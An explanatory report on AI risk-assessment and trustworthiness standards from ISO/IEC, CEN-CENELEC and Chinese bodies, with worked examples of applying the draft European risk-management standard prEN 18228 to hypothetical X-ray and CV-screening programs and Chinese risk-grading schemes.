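# National standards for AI risk assessment and trustworthiness evaluation: what they require and how they are used

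## What is an AI standard, and what kinds are there?

A standard is a document, agreed in a recognised standards body, that sets out requirements, guidance or test methods for repeated use. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* defines it as having rules that may apply either to activities or to their results. A toy-safety standard can set a limit for the toy itself, but many artificial intelligence (AI) standards apply only to the activity, meaning how a company plans, documents and checks its work, and set no limit for the finished system.

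The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states what a "high-risk" system (one whose errors could damage people's health, safety or rights) must achieve, but mostly leaves the method open. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every company would have to invent its own way to prove its system is adequate, and every assessor would have to judge that proof from scratch. Following a standard is normally voluntary, and the pressure to follow one comes from a law that refers to it or a customer who writes it into a contract.

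### Who issues standards

Two international bodies in Geneva matter most for AI standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic ones. Information technology concerns both, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1, which has a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the subcommittee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, with 49 countries' standards bodies as participating members and 26 as observers. SC 42 has working groups on foundations, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computing methods, and shares further groups with other committees, including one on testing and one on conformity assessment.

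CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. They are non-profit associations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. To support the AI Act, the European Commission has asked it for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

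The national bodies below these, such as the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI, send delegates to the international committees and publish the resulting standards at home. Unlike DIN and BSI, SAC is a government agency. Technical committees do much of the Chinese drafting. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity, handles AI security. The subcommittee TC28/SC42, which mirrors the international SC 42 and is easily confused with it, handles general AI technology.

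### How an international text becomes a national standard

An ISO or IEC standard becomes a national standard only when a national body adopts it, and its prefix then shows which bodies it came through. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, in 2023, and by January 2024 BSI was promoting it in Britain as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. China can adopt ISO and IEC texts word for word or with changes, according to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a Chinese survey of AI standards worldwide.

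National bodies must adopt European Standards, which carry the prefix EN. While experts draft one, member countries must stop their own work on the subject, under a rule called "standstill". The draft then goes to a public enquiry, where anyone with an interest may comment, and the national bodies cast weighted votes. If they approve it unanimously, it goes straight to publication. If it needs technical changes, the committee revises it and puts it to a second, formal vote. After publication, every member must adopt the text unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard, according to CEN's *Implementation of European Standards*. Members normally have six months to do both, according to CEN's *Date of withdrawal*. The same text is therefore published as DIN EN in Germany and BS EN in Britain, and it replaces 34 national standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*.

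European standards bodies often adopt international standards. Under agreements signed in Vienna and Frankfurt, CEN works with ISO and CENELEC with the IEC, and either European body can adopt an international text whole. By the World Internet Conference's count, 12 of the 15 standards that JTC 21 had published by June 2025 came from ISO and the IEC. But the European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality-management system that the AI Act requires of companies, and asked for a new European standard, EN 18286, in its place. In October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, which made it a "harmonised standard" and gave those who follow it a presumption of conformity with the law.

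### China's labels

A Chinese standard's number shows much of its legal status. The NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2017) provides for national, industry, local, association and enterprise standards, and only national standards can be mandatory.

The letters GB, from *guobiao* ("national standard"), mark a mandatory standard. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails to meet it, and the law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, and national security. One AI example is GB 45438-2025, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content. The Standardization Administration of China ordered another in a notice dated 27 June 2026, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). It will cover the security of applications built on AI agents, which are programs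 that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The notice allows 18 months for the project, until the end of 2027.

GB/T marks a recommended national standard, and the T stands for *tuijian* ("recommended"). The state encourages but does not require companies to use these standards, though one can become binding in practice when a regulator relies on it. GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, is an example.

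If an industry needs uniform rules and no recommended national standard exists, the responsible ministry can issue an industry standard. Each industry has its own prefix, such as YD/T for communications. An association standard, which the official English translation calls a "community standard", has a number beginning with T/. A trade association or an alliance of companies writes it for its own members or for anyone else who wants to adopt it. One example is T/CESA 1026-2018, the China Electronics Standardization Association's standard on assessing deep-learning algorithms.

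Voluntary standards may not set technical requirements below the mandatory ones. They can also become binding, because the law requires a company to announce which standards it applies and then to meet them. If its products do not meet them, the company bears civil liability. This applies even to an association standard that the company could have ignored.

The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in many of the titles, covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate attack). Translators chose between the two case by case in the English version of *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the plan for AI standards that China's industry ministry (MIIT) issued with three other agencies. English versions of the same Chinese title can therefore differ only because their translators chose different words.

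### "Shall", "should" and the annexes

ISO, the IEC, CEN and CENELEC all draft standards using the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, which gives a few verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. In the ISO/IEC (2004) edition, "should" marks a course of action as preferred "but not necessarily required".

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. For example, if a clause reads "The provider shall keep the results of every test", a provider that has thrown away one set of results has failed the clause. (The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) If the clause used "should" instead, the provider would only have ignored advice, and an auditor would have no failure to record. A long document made up of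 recommendations can therefore be very useful to an engineer without giving anyone grounds to say that a company has fallen short of it.

Annexes are similarly divided into normative and informative. In its training slides for drafters, *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, treats a normative annex as an integral part of the requirements and an informative annex as material that helps the reader understand them. So a detailed list of AI risks in an informative annex is not binding unless a clause in the main text requires its use. Harmonised standards have an especially important annex, the Z annex, which matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law.

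Some documents are entirely informative. JTC 21 has been drafting a technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, to explain how the standards for the AI Act fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report contains neither requirements nor guidance. In a document's number, "TR" stands for "technical report", and "pr" at the start of a European number means the document is still a draft.

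### The basic terms, with an example

A hypothetical company sells hospitals a program that reads chest X-rays and flags suspected pneumonia. The program's intended purpose consists of that use and the conditions for which the company says the program is fit.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. One hazard here is that the program reads images from portable scanners badly, and the harm would be a patient going home untreated. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, so the same weakness poses a small risk in a hospital that has one portable scanner and a large risk in a field clinic that has only portable scanners. The company can reduce the risk, for instance by having a radiologist also read every portable image. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

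Trustworthiness is the ability to meet the expectations of the people concerned in a way that somebody can verify. It is too broad to measure directly, so standards usually break it down into properties such as robustness, accuracy and fairness. A metric is a defined calculation that turns test results into a number. One metric for the X-ray program is sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds. If the program flags 184 of 200 patients with pneumonia, its sensitivity is 184 ÷ 200 = 0.92. A pass mark is the value the metric has to reach. The program would pass if the mark were 0.90 but fail if it were 0.95.

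With only 200 patients, the measured sensitivity of 0.92 could differ from the true value by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.87 to 0.95, so the result does not firmly establish that the program reaches 0.90. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-related metrics.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. The maker or an outside body can carry it out.

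### Four types of document

Most documents relevant to AI risk and trustworthiness fall into four types, and a buyer of the X-ray program would learn something different from each.

Vocabulary standards define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989:2022 does for AI. Two laboratories that report on "robustness" can compare their findings only if they mean the same thing by the word. No program can pass or fail a vocabulary standard, so a company's claim to "comply" with ISO/IEC 22989 gives no information about its product.

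ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, such as how it assigns responsibility, handles risks and reviews its own performance. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it, and a companion document, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditing bodies. The hospital can take such a certificate as evidence that the X-ray company had certain processes in place at the time of the audit, but the certificate does not include the 0.92 figure. A certified company could follow its processes and still sell a program that misses one case in five, if its own criteria allowed it.

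A risk-assessment process is more closely tied to the product, because a company applies it to a particular system with a particular use. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 covers one form, impact assessment, in which an organisation works out how its system could affect individuals, society and the environment. ISO/IEC 23894:2023 gives more general guidance on managing AI risk, and JTC 21's draft prEN 18228 covers risk management for the AI Act. The hospital would learn from a good assessment which hazards the company considered and what it did about each, but not whether the company's estimates were right. Bisconti and Galisai concede that the likelihood of a hazard is hard to estimate for a novel model, and a company can only assess the hazards it has thought of.

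Test and evaluation specifications describe how to measure a system, and can produce results that an independent laboratory could check. SESEC, a project that keeps a European standards expert in China, lists T/CESA 1026-2018, the association standard on deep-learning algorithms, among its Chinese examples. A result holds for the version and data used in the test, and an update to the program may change it. Deciding whether the system is good enough also requires a pass mark, which is difficult to set in a general AI standard. Bisconti and Galisai observe that a miss rate acceptable for content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the tests and that separate documents in each sector set the thresholds. SC 42 plans an international series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 expects the parts on systems that continue to learn,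 and on the capabilities of testing tools, to be at least five years away.

A standard's title is an unreliable guide to its type. In MIIT's scheme, the heading "testing and evaluation" also covers assessments of how mature a company's capabilities are, which this report classifies as judgments about an organisation. Some documents also combine types. GB/T 45654-2025 sets requirements for how a company handles its training data, and it also includes tests, with pass marks, for its model's output.

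### The main documents

Where the last column gives an earlier date, the status is the one on that date.

| Number | Issuer | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | Vocabulary | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | Management system | Published |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | Guidance on risk management | Published |
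| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | Impact assessment | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | Testing | Incomplete; some parts planned for 2030 or later |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC (JTC 21) | Quality-management system | Published; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | CEN and CENELEC (JTC 21) | Risk-management process | Draft (May 2026) |
| GB 45438-2025 | China (SAC) | Mandatory requirements for labelling AI-generated content | In force |
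| GB/T 45654-2025 | China (SAC) | Recommended requirements and tests for generative AI services | In force |
| Plan 20263116-Q-252 | China (SAC) | Mandatory security requirements for AI agent applications | Project approved June 2026; due at the end of 2027 |
| T/CESA 1026-2018 | China Electronics Standardization Association | Test and evaluation specification | Published |

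## How does a standard tell a company to assess the risks of an AI system?

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify, estimate and address the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout its life. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges this or how. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, reprints the article in its *Risk management guideline* (2025) for companies. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, is writing prEN 18228 to supply a method.

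The text is still a draft. JTC 21 opened it to public enquiry in May 2026, and Germany took comments on a German and English edition until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page for the draft, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, but a lot can change before then. The committee's quality management standard, now published as EN 18286, drew 1,288 comments at its enquiry and failed to win enough votes, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

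The public sample of CEN-CENELEC's 71-page draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), includes the contents list, introduction, scope and most of the definitions, but not the clauses that set out the steps. The headings of those clauses closely follow ISO 14971:2019, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The draft also credits its definitions of hazard, risk and residual risk to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which was written for committees that deal with safety. These two documents are the best guide to what the missing clauses are likely to require, though the draft may differ in detail.

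| Step | Clause in prEN 18228 (draft) | Clause in ISO 14971:2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | 6.2.1, 6.2.2 | 5.2 |
| Characteristics that affect risk | 6.2.3 | 5.3 |
| Hazards and hazardous situations | 6.2.4 (adds "risk scenarios") | 5.4 |
| Risk estimation | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Risk evaluation | 7 | 6 |
| Testing | 8 | No separate clause |
| Risk control | 9.1, 9.2 | 7.1, 7.2 |
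| Residual risk | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Weighing benefits against risk | No separate clause | 7.4 |
| Overall residual risk | 10 | 8 |
| Review | 11 | 9 |
| Monitoring, including after release | 12 | 10 |

### What the system is for, and how people will misuse it

A hypothetical company sells employers a program that screens CVs. Each year the program reads applications from 200,000 people, rejects some of them and passes the rest to a recruiter. The AI Act classifies this kind of recruitment software as high-risk.

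The company starts by writing down the program's intended purpose. The draft uses the AI Act's definition, under which the purpose depends on everything the provider tells its customers, including in advertisements and sales material. If a brochure offers the program to hospitals for hiring nurses, hiring nurses is part of its intended purpose, even if the engineers tested it only on applications for office jobs.

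The company also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Under the draft, misuse can be intentional or unintentional. For example, an employer might use the program to decide whom to lay off, or a recruiter with too little time might stop looking at the rejected applications. Because the definition mentions other AI systems, the company should also consider applicants who use AI tools to tailor their CVs to the program.

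After that, the company lists the characteristics of the program that affect its risks. Under ISO 14971, medical-device makers list the characteristics that could affect safety and, where appropriate, set limits for them. For the CV program, the list might record that it learned from ten years of hiring decisions, that it reads only two languages, and that each employer can choose its own cut-off score.

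### From a hazard to a harm

Most hazards harm no one until something else happens, so the draft separates the hazard from the hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it. A "risk scenario" comes between the two and roughly corresponds to the sequence or combination of events in ISO 14971.

In the CV program, the hazard is that the model learned from past decisions to treat a career gap as a sign of a weak candidate. In one risk scenario, a well-qualified woman who spent three years caring for a child applies for a job, and the program scores her below the cut-off. The hazardous situation is that her application has been rejected and nobody will read it. The harm is that she loses the chance of an interview for a reason unrelated to her ability. Marking applicants down for career gaps could amount to indirect discrimination under EU law, which does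 not protect people with career gaps as such but does protect women and people with disabilities, who may have gaps more often than others.

Separating the stages helps because the company can intervene at each one. It could retrain the model, let employers set a lower cut-off, or have someone read the rejected applications. Annex A of the draft has a table of examples that runs from hazards to harms, but the annex is informative, so a company does not have to work through it.

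ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to look for hazards in normal operation as well as in faults. This matters for AI because the CV program is not malfunctioning when it marks down career gaps. The Spanish guide instead bases the search on threats that exploit vulnerabilities. In AESIA's example, an outsider contaminates the training data of a program that recommends employees for promotion. A company that looked only for attackers and faults would miss the career-gap problem, which comes from genuine data and a model that works as built.

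### Estimating the risk

The company now has to estimate how probable the harm is and how severe. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 200,000 applicants have a career gap, and that the program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of those who do. "Wrongly" here means that an experienced recruiter would have kept the application. If nobody corrects the errors, the number of people harmed each year is:

200,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1,000

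An informative annex to ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into P1, the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that it then leads to harm. For a randomly chosen applicant to the CV program, P1 is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. P2 is 1 as long as nobody reads the rejected CVs, so the probability of harm is also 0.005, or one applicant in 200.

To estimate the 10 per cent, the company could ask recruiters to read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the program's scores. For a new model in a new use, it may have no good data. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer in this position lists the possible consequences and bases its decisions on those. This is better than inventing a probability, but it makes risks hard to compare.

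Severity is harder to assess than the head count because a lost interview matters much more to somebody who has been out of work for a year than to somebody with three other offers. The draft's definition of a vulnerable group can include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, and its notes list job loss and changes in health as circumstances that can make a person temporarily vulnerable. Many of the applicants with career gaps would fit that description. Under a note to the draft's definition of severity, it need not be a number, so the company could use grades such as "minor" and "serious" if it explained what they meant.

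### Evaluating and testing

The company next compares the estimate with its risk acceptability criteria, the rules it set beforehand for deciding whether it may accept a risk. Suppose its limit is 500 wrongly rejected applicants a year for any one hazard. The estimate of 1,000 exceeds that limit, so the company has to reduce the risk.

Unlike ISO 14971, the draft has a separate clause on testing. It takes its definition of testing from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series on software testing, and requires the provider to keep a written test plan in its risk management file. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires providers to define their metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before they test. The CV company could prepare pairs of applications identical except for a three-year gap and count how often the program accepts one but rejects the other.

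Some problems appear only in use, and the draft has a clause on "real-world conditions testing", which it defines as temporary testing in the intended setting, outside a laboratory or simulation. If the company tested its program on real job applicants, they would be test subjects, and the company might need their informed consent. An applicant could lose an interview because of a mistake during the test, so the test itself needs a risk assessment.

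### Reducing the risk and counting what remains

The draft sets out a "hierarchy of risk control". The hierarchy in Guide 51 and ISO 14971 puts safer design first, then protective measures, then information for users. Article 9 follows a similar order, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", control those they cannot eliminate, and give users the information they need.

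For the CV company, safer design would mean retraining the model so that it no longer penalises career gaps. Deleting the career-gap field might not be enough, because a model can infer a gap from job dates. As a protective measure, a recruiter could read the rejected applications. A warning in the manual that the program handles career gaps badly would come last, since it relies on a busy recruiter remembering it.

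Suppose the company chooses human review, and the reviewers catch 70 per cent of the wrongful rejections. P2 falls from 1 to 0.3, and 300 people are still wrongly rejected each year, which is within the limit of 500. The hierarchy still applies when the limit is met, so the company should first have tried to fix the model, or be able to explain why it could not.

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to verify that each control is in place and that it works. The CV company might add 100 wrongly rejected applications to the reviewers' pile and find that they catch 70. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 78 per cent, which would leave between about 220 and 400 people wrongly rejected. The reviewers may also do worse in ordinary work than in a test, especially if they can see the program's low scores. If they caught only 40 per cent, 600 people would be left,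 which is over the company's limit. JTC 21 is drafting a separate standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as published for comment in August 2026.

The company then has to consider its hazards together, because Article 9 requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable as well as the risk from each hazard. Suppose the program also misreads foreign qualifications, and 250 people a year are wrongly rejected for that reason even after review. Each hazard affects fewer than 500 people a year, but together they affect 550 if nobody belongs to both groups. The draft has a separate clause on setting criteria for the overall risk, so the company cannot assume that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together.

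ISO 14971 contains one step with no matching heading in the AI draft. If a residual risk is above the limit and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the risk against the device's medical benefits. A patient can reasonably accept a dangerous implant that is likely to save her life. The argument is much weaker for the CV program, because the employer gets most of the benefit and the errors harm the applicants. JTC 21 may have dropped the step for that reason, or covered it in another clause.

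### Review, and monitoring after release

The next step in the draft is a risk management review. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer does this review before selling the device, and checks that it has carried out its plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that it has a way to collect information once the device is in use. This information matters because the risk estimates depend on conditions that can change while the software stays the same.

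Suppose a recession raises the share of applicants with career gaps from 5 to 10 per cent. If the error rate and the review stay the same, the number wrongly rejected after review doubles from 300 to 600 and exceeds the limit. The company would notice only if it kept track of who was applying. The draft divides this monitoring into collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. In ISO 14971, the review covers, among other things, whether a new hazard has appeared and whether the state of the art has changed. The manufacturer must then consider whether to act on devices already in use.

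Monitoring depends on records of what the system did. prEN 18228 makes only one other document binding by reference, the draft prEN 18229-1, which in May 2026 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, JTC 21 had split that draft into three, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The reference will need correcting before publication, and until the logging text is settled, it is unclear which records prEN 18228 will rely on.

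### The company sets its own limit

The company chose the limit of 500 itself. A rival with an identical program might set its limit at 100, find that 300 is too many, and improve the program before selling it. Both companies could comply with the draft, because CEN-CENELEC's text requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting risks but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The draft's sentence on this comes almost word for word from the scope of ISO 14971, with "manufacturers" changed to "providers". It was added late. The scope that ETUC described in February 2026, while JTC 21 was seeking approval for a revised one, included methods for determining whether a provider's measures could achieve "an acceptable level of risk". That wording suggested some test of whether a company had done enough, though not a numerical threshold. The May version leaves the criteria to the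 provider, unlike the Chinese standards that sort risks into four grades.

There is a good argument for leaving the number out. ISO 14971 covers both thermometers and pacemakers, and no single limit would make sense for both. AI systems vary even more. Bisconti and Galisai made the same point about error rates in content moderation and medical diagnosis. A common limit would work badly even within recruitment. A limit of 100 wrongful rejections a year would be demanding for a program with 200,000 applicants, but a program with 400 could wrongly reject a quarter of them and still pass.

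A percentage would avoid that problem, but somebody has to decide what it is a percentage of. The 300 people left after review are 0.15 per cent of all applicants and 3 per cent of the 10,000 applicants with career gaps. A company whose criterion was "no more than 0.2 per cent of applicants" would accept the program, and one whose criterion was "no more than 2 per cent of any group" would not, although both criteria are objective in the sense that anybody can check the arithmetic.

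The argument against this is that providers set the limits they are judged by. A company earns money by selling its product and loses money by delaying it, so it has a reason to choose a generous limit. It could even run its tests, see the figure of 300, and then set the limit at 500. A dated plan would make this harder, and the draft has clauses on a risk management plan, a policy for setting the criteria, and the responsibilities of management. Its Annex D covers the objective evidence behind the criteria, but that annex is also informative.

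The draft takes from Guide 51 the idea that an acceptable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", but the provider's managers apply those values. The draft defines consultation, with a note that it is useful for making sure that different views count when a provider sets its criteria. It also defines "proxies", such as charities and advocacy groups, who can represent the people affected. A strong duty to consult them would considerably weaken the complaint that providers grade themselves, but the note does not create one.

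*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2025) connects acceptable residual risk with proportionality and with the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle, which is used in British safety law, requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second reviewer, at €60,000 a year, would reduce the remaining errors from 300 to 90. The company would pay about €290 for each of the 210 applicants spared an error. To stop at 300, it would have to argue that this cost was grossly disproportionate, whether its limit was 500 errors or 100.

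This seems a better rule than a limit the company picks for itself, because an outsider can challenge the reasoning. Someone must still decide what a fair chance of an interview is worth. The rule may also be more lenient than Article 9, which requires improvements in design as far as technically feasible and does not mention cost at that point. Other parts of the article are less strict, since it covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information, and refers to an "appropriate balance" between measures. AESIA tells companies that they may consider the cost of a measure.

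There is a strong case for leaving a universal number out of a general standard, but providers need not always set their own limits. A committee on recruitment software could agree on a limit and what to measure it against, as Bisconti and Galisai propose for sector documents in general. Without such a document, an auditor using prEN 18228 could probably fail a company that had no criteria or ignored its own. To fail a company because 500 was too many, the auditor would need some other ground, such as a law against discrimination.

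### Harm without damage

Guide 51 defines harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. JTC 21's draft adds interference with fundamental rights, and it counts damage to property or the environment only if the damage can lead to an injury or to an interference with somebody's rights.

Under the second change, a warehouse robot that destroyed an empty building might cause no "harm" in the risk assessment, as long as nobody's health or rights were at risk. Yet the draft also copies the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property. A provider could therefore face a kind of serious incident that its risk assessment did not have to cover.

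The first change is much bigger. The draft defines interference as an impairment of the protection that a right provides, and a note explains that no material or immaterial loss is necessary. Looking at a person's private information without her consent interferes with her right to privacy even if nothing else happens to her. Secret surveillance can do so even if she never finds out. If the CV program collected applicants' social-media posts without permission, it could harm even an applicant who got the job and was happy with it.

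The draft allows providers to take into account a person's belief that a system has violated her rights, but does not treat that belief as decisive. Whether the system has interfered with her rights is a legal question, and the company's engineers will often need a lawyer to answer it.

The draft also divides rights by how strongly the law protects them. Nobody may limit an absolute right, even in a declared emergency. The ban on torture is the standard example in European law. The law permits interference with a qualified right, such as privacy, under certain conditions, which is why an employer may lawfully read a CV full of personal details. Many fundamental rights bind only the state, so the draft adds a category of "privately enforceable" rights, which companies as well as states have a legal responsibility to protect.

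### Why probability times severity fits rights badly

Some methods calculate risks to rights numerically. AESIA defines risk as impact multiplied by probability. MediaLaws (2025) published a scoring sheet for a system called LoanLens that averages two scores, one for the intensity of an effect on a right and one for the effort needed to remedy it, and multiplies the average by a score for likelihood. Before deployment, human dignity gets 10 for intensity, 2 for effort and 1 for likelihood, which gives a final score of 6. The freedom to conduct a business gets the same scores.

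The equal scores concern one system, so they do not mean that the two rights matter equally in general. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable, while governments may limit the freedom to conduct a business in many ways for ordinary reasons of policy. If a company accepted every risk that scored 6 or less, it would treat an interference with dignity, which nothing can justify, in the same way as a lawful limit on business.

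A low probability of violating an absolute right also cannot offset the severity of the violation. A very unlikely injury may be acceptable in product safety, but a practice that violates an absolute right is unlawful even if it is rare. No provider can show that the probability of a violation is exactly zero, however, and the law forbids the violation itself, not every remote chance of one. An estimate of probability therefore still helps a provider decide when it has done enough to prevent a violation.

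Qualified rights raise a different problem, because whether an interference is lawful depends mostly on the reason for it. The European Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025), written for the Commission's own assessments of new policies, includes checks on whether a limitation is necessary and proportionate and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Two CV programs might both collect applicants' dates of birth. The probability of interference with privacy is 1 in each case and the severity is the same, so their risk scores would be identical. But if one employer needs the date because the law sets a minimum age for the job, and the other collects it out of habit, only the first has a good justification.

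Adding up the people harmed causes another problem. The CV company's reviewers cut wrongful rejections from 1,000 to 300, a real improvement for 700 applicants. But each of the other 300 may still have a claim to equal treatment, and a total below 500 does not refute that claim.

Critics complain more broadly that the AI Act protects rights through a system designed for products. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* discusses the Act under the heading of protecting fundamental rights "through product safety tools". Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". The post adds that only a narrow class of deployers (organisations that use AI systems) must carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. These are mainly public bodies, so a private employer that bought the CV program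 would usually have no such duty. The provider's risk assessment could then be the only systematic assessment of the risks to applicants' rights before the program went into use.

The draft refers to a "combination" of probability and severity but does not require anyone to multiply them. Rights specialists use the two ideas as well. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to rights impact assessments in December 2025. According to ETUC, organisations following the guide deliberate on how severe and how likely the negative impacts are, and involve people who might be affected. The CV company, too, could have discovered its 1,000 wrongful rejections only by counting, since few of those applicants would have known enough to complain. Estimating probability and severity is thus a good way to find problems and decide which to tackle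 first, but it cannot settle whether an interference is lawful.

Providers need a method for answering that second question. d.pia.lab, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the Commission in *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (2025) that the notion of a risk to fundamental rights "remains unclear". It asked for examples and for a method of assessing how far a system interferes with a right. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) also called for practical guidance in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), which it based on interviews with AI developers, sellers and users. Mantelero (2024) set out elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*.

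The draft's Annex C addresses some of this. According to DIN's detailed contents list, it covers who has a legal obligation to respect rights, how to assess the extent of an interference, and the scope, strength and character of a right. A provider must include rights in its assessment because the definition of harm includes them, but the annex is informative, so the provider need not follow its advice on how to judge them. JTC 21 also plans a separate technical report on impact assessment and fundamental rights, according to Portail Qualité.

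### Risk to the applicant or risk to the company

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO 31000 and uses the same definition.

Under that definition, the 300 wrongly rejected applicants matter to the CV company only if they affect its objectives. They might sue, or a newspaper might report the story and drive customers away. If the applicants never find out and the employers fill their jobs with other good people, the effect on the company's objectives could be close to nothing. Under prEN 18228, there would still be 300 harms. The draft's scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", and it covers ISO 31000 in a separate informative annex.

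A company can narrow the gap by making fairness one of its objectives, as ISO/IEC 23894 suggests, but it is free to give fairness little weight. The two definitions also lead to different remedies. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to share a risk with others, for instance through insurance, or to take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. Insurance would protect the CV company against the cost of a discrimination claim, but it would not help applicants get interviews.

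The Spanish guide mixes the two approaches. AESIA tells providers to pay particular attention to health, safety and fundamental rights, but its first step is to determine the organisation's "risk appetite", a term from corporate risk management, and it lists insurance as one way to deal with a risk. It also names both prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 23894 as the future basis for risk assessment under the AI Act. A provider that uses both will need two lists, because insuring against a risk can remove it from the list of threats to the company but not from the list of harms to applicants.

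## How do China's standards grade risks and the organisations that manage them?

The European draft lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas Chinese documents provide predefined grades. An industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026, grades individual risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document from the cybersecurity committee TC260, sets levels based on what an AI application does and how many people use it. A national standard, GB/T 46347-2025, grades the organisation that manages the risks.

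A single fault illustrates the difference. A hypothetical online retailer has 3 million customers and an AI agent that answers their questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. The agent holds 40,000 conversations a month. In about one in every 2,000, it gives a customer somebody else's address and phone number, exposing the personal details of roughly 20 people a month.

| Document | What it grades | Grades | Status in December 2026 |
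|---|---|---|---|
| YD/T 7173-2026 | A risk | Severe, high, medium, low | In force since 1 November 2026 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | The risk of an AI application | Five levels in the 2025 edition | Guidance; third edition released in September 2026 |
| GB/T 46347-2025 | An organisation | Capability levels, covering six areas | In force since 5 October 2025 |

### Grading the risk

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry MIIT, wrote YD/T 7173-2026 with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies. MIIT approved the standard in July 2026, and CAICT published an explanation of it in August, which Song (2026) reported in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*. The standard sets requirements for the internal structure, processes and technical protections of organisations that develop or use AI,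 including a requirement to grade risks.

The departments that develop or use a system grade each risk they have identified according to its impact, including any harm to other organisations. In CAICT's examples for the bottom and top grades, a risk is low if it would cause an organisation a small financial loss or minor damage to its reputation. It is severe if it would halt the organisation's key business, leak its key data, seriously damage its property or ruin its reputation.

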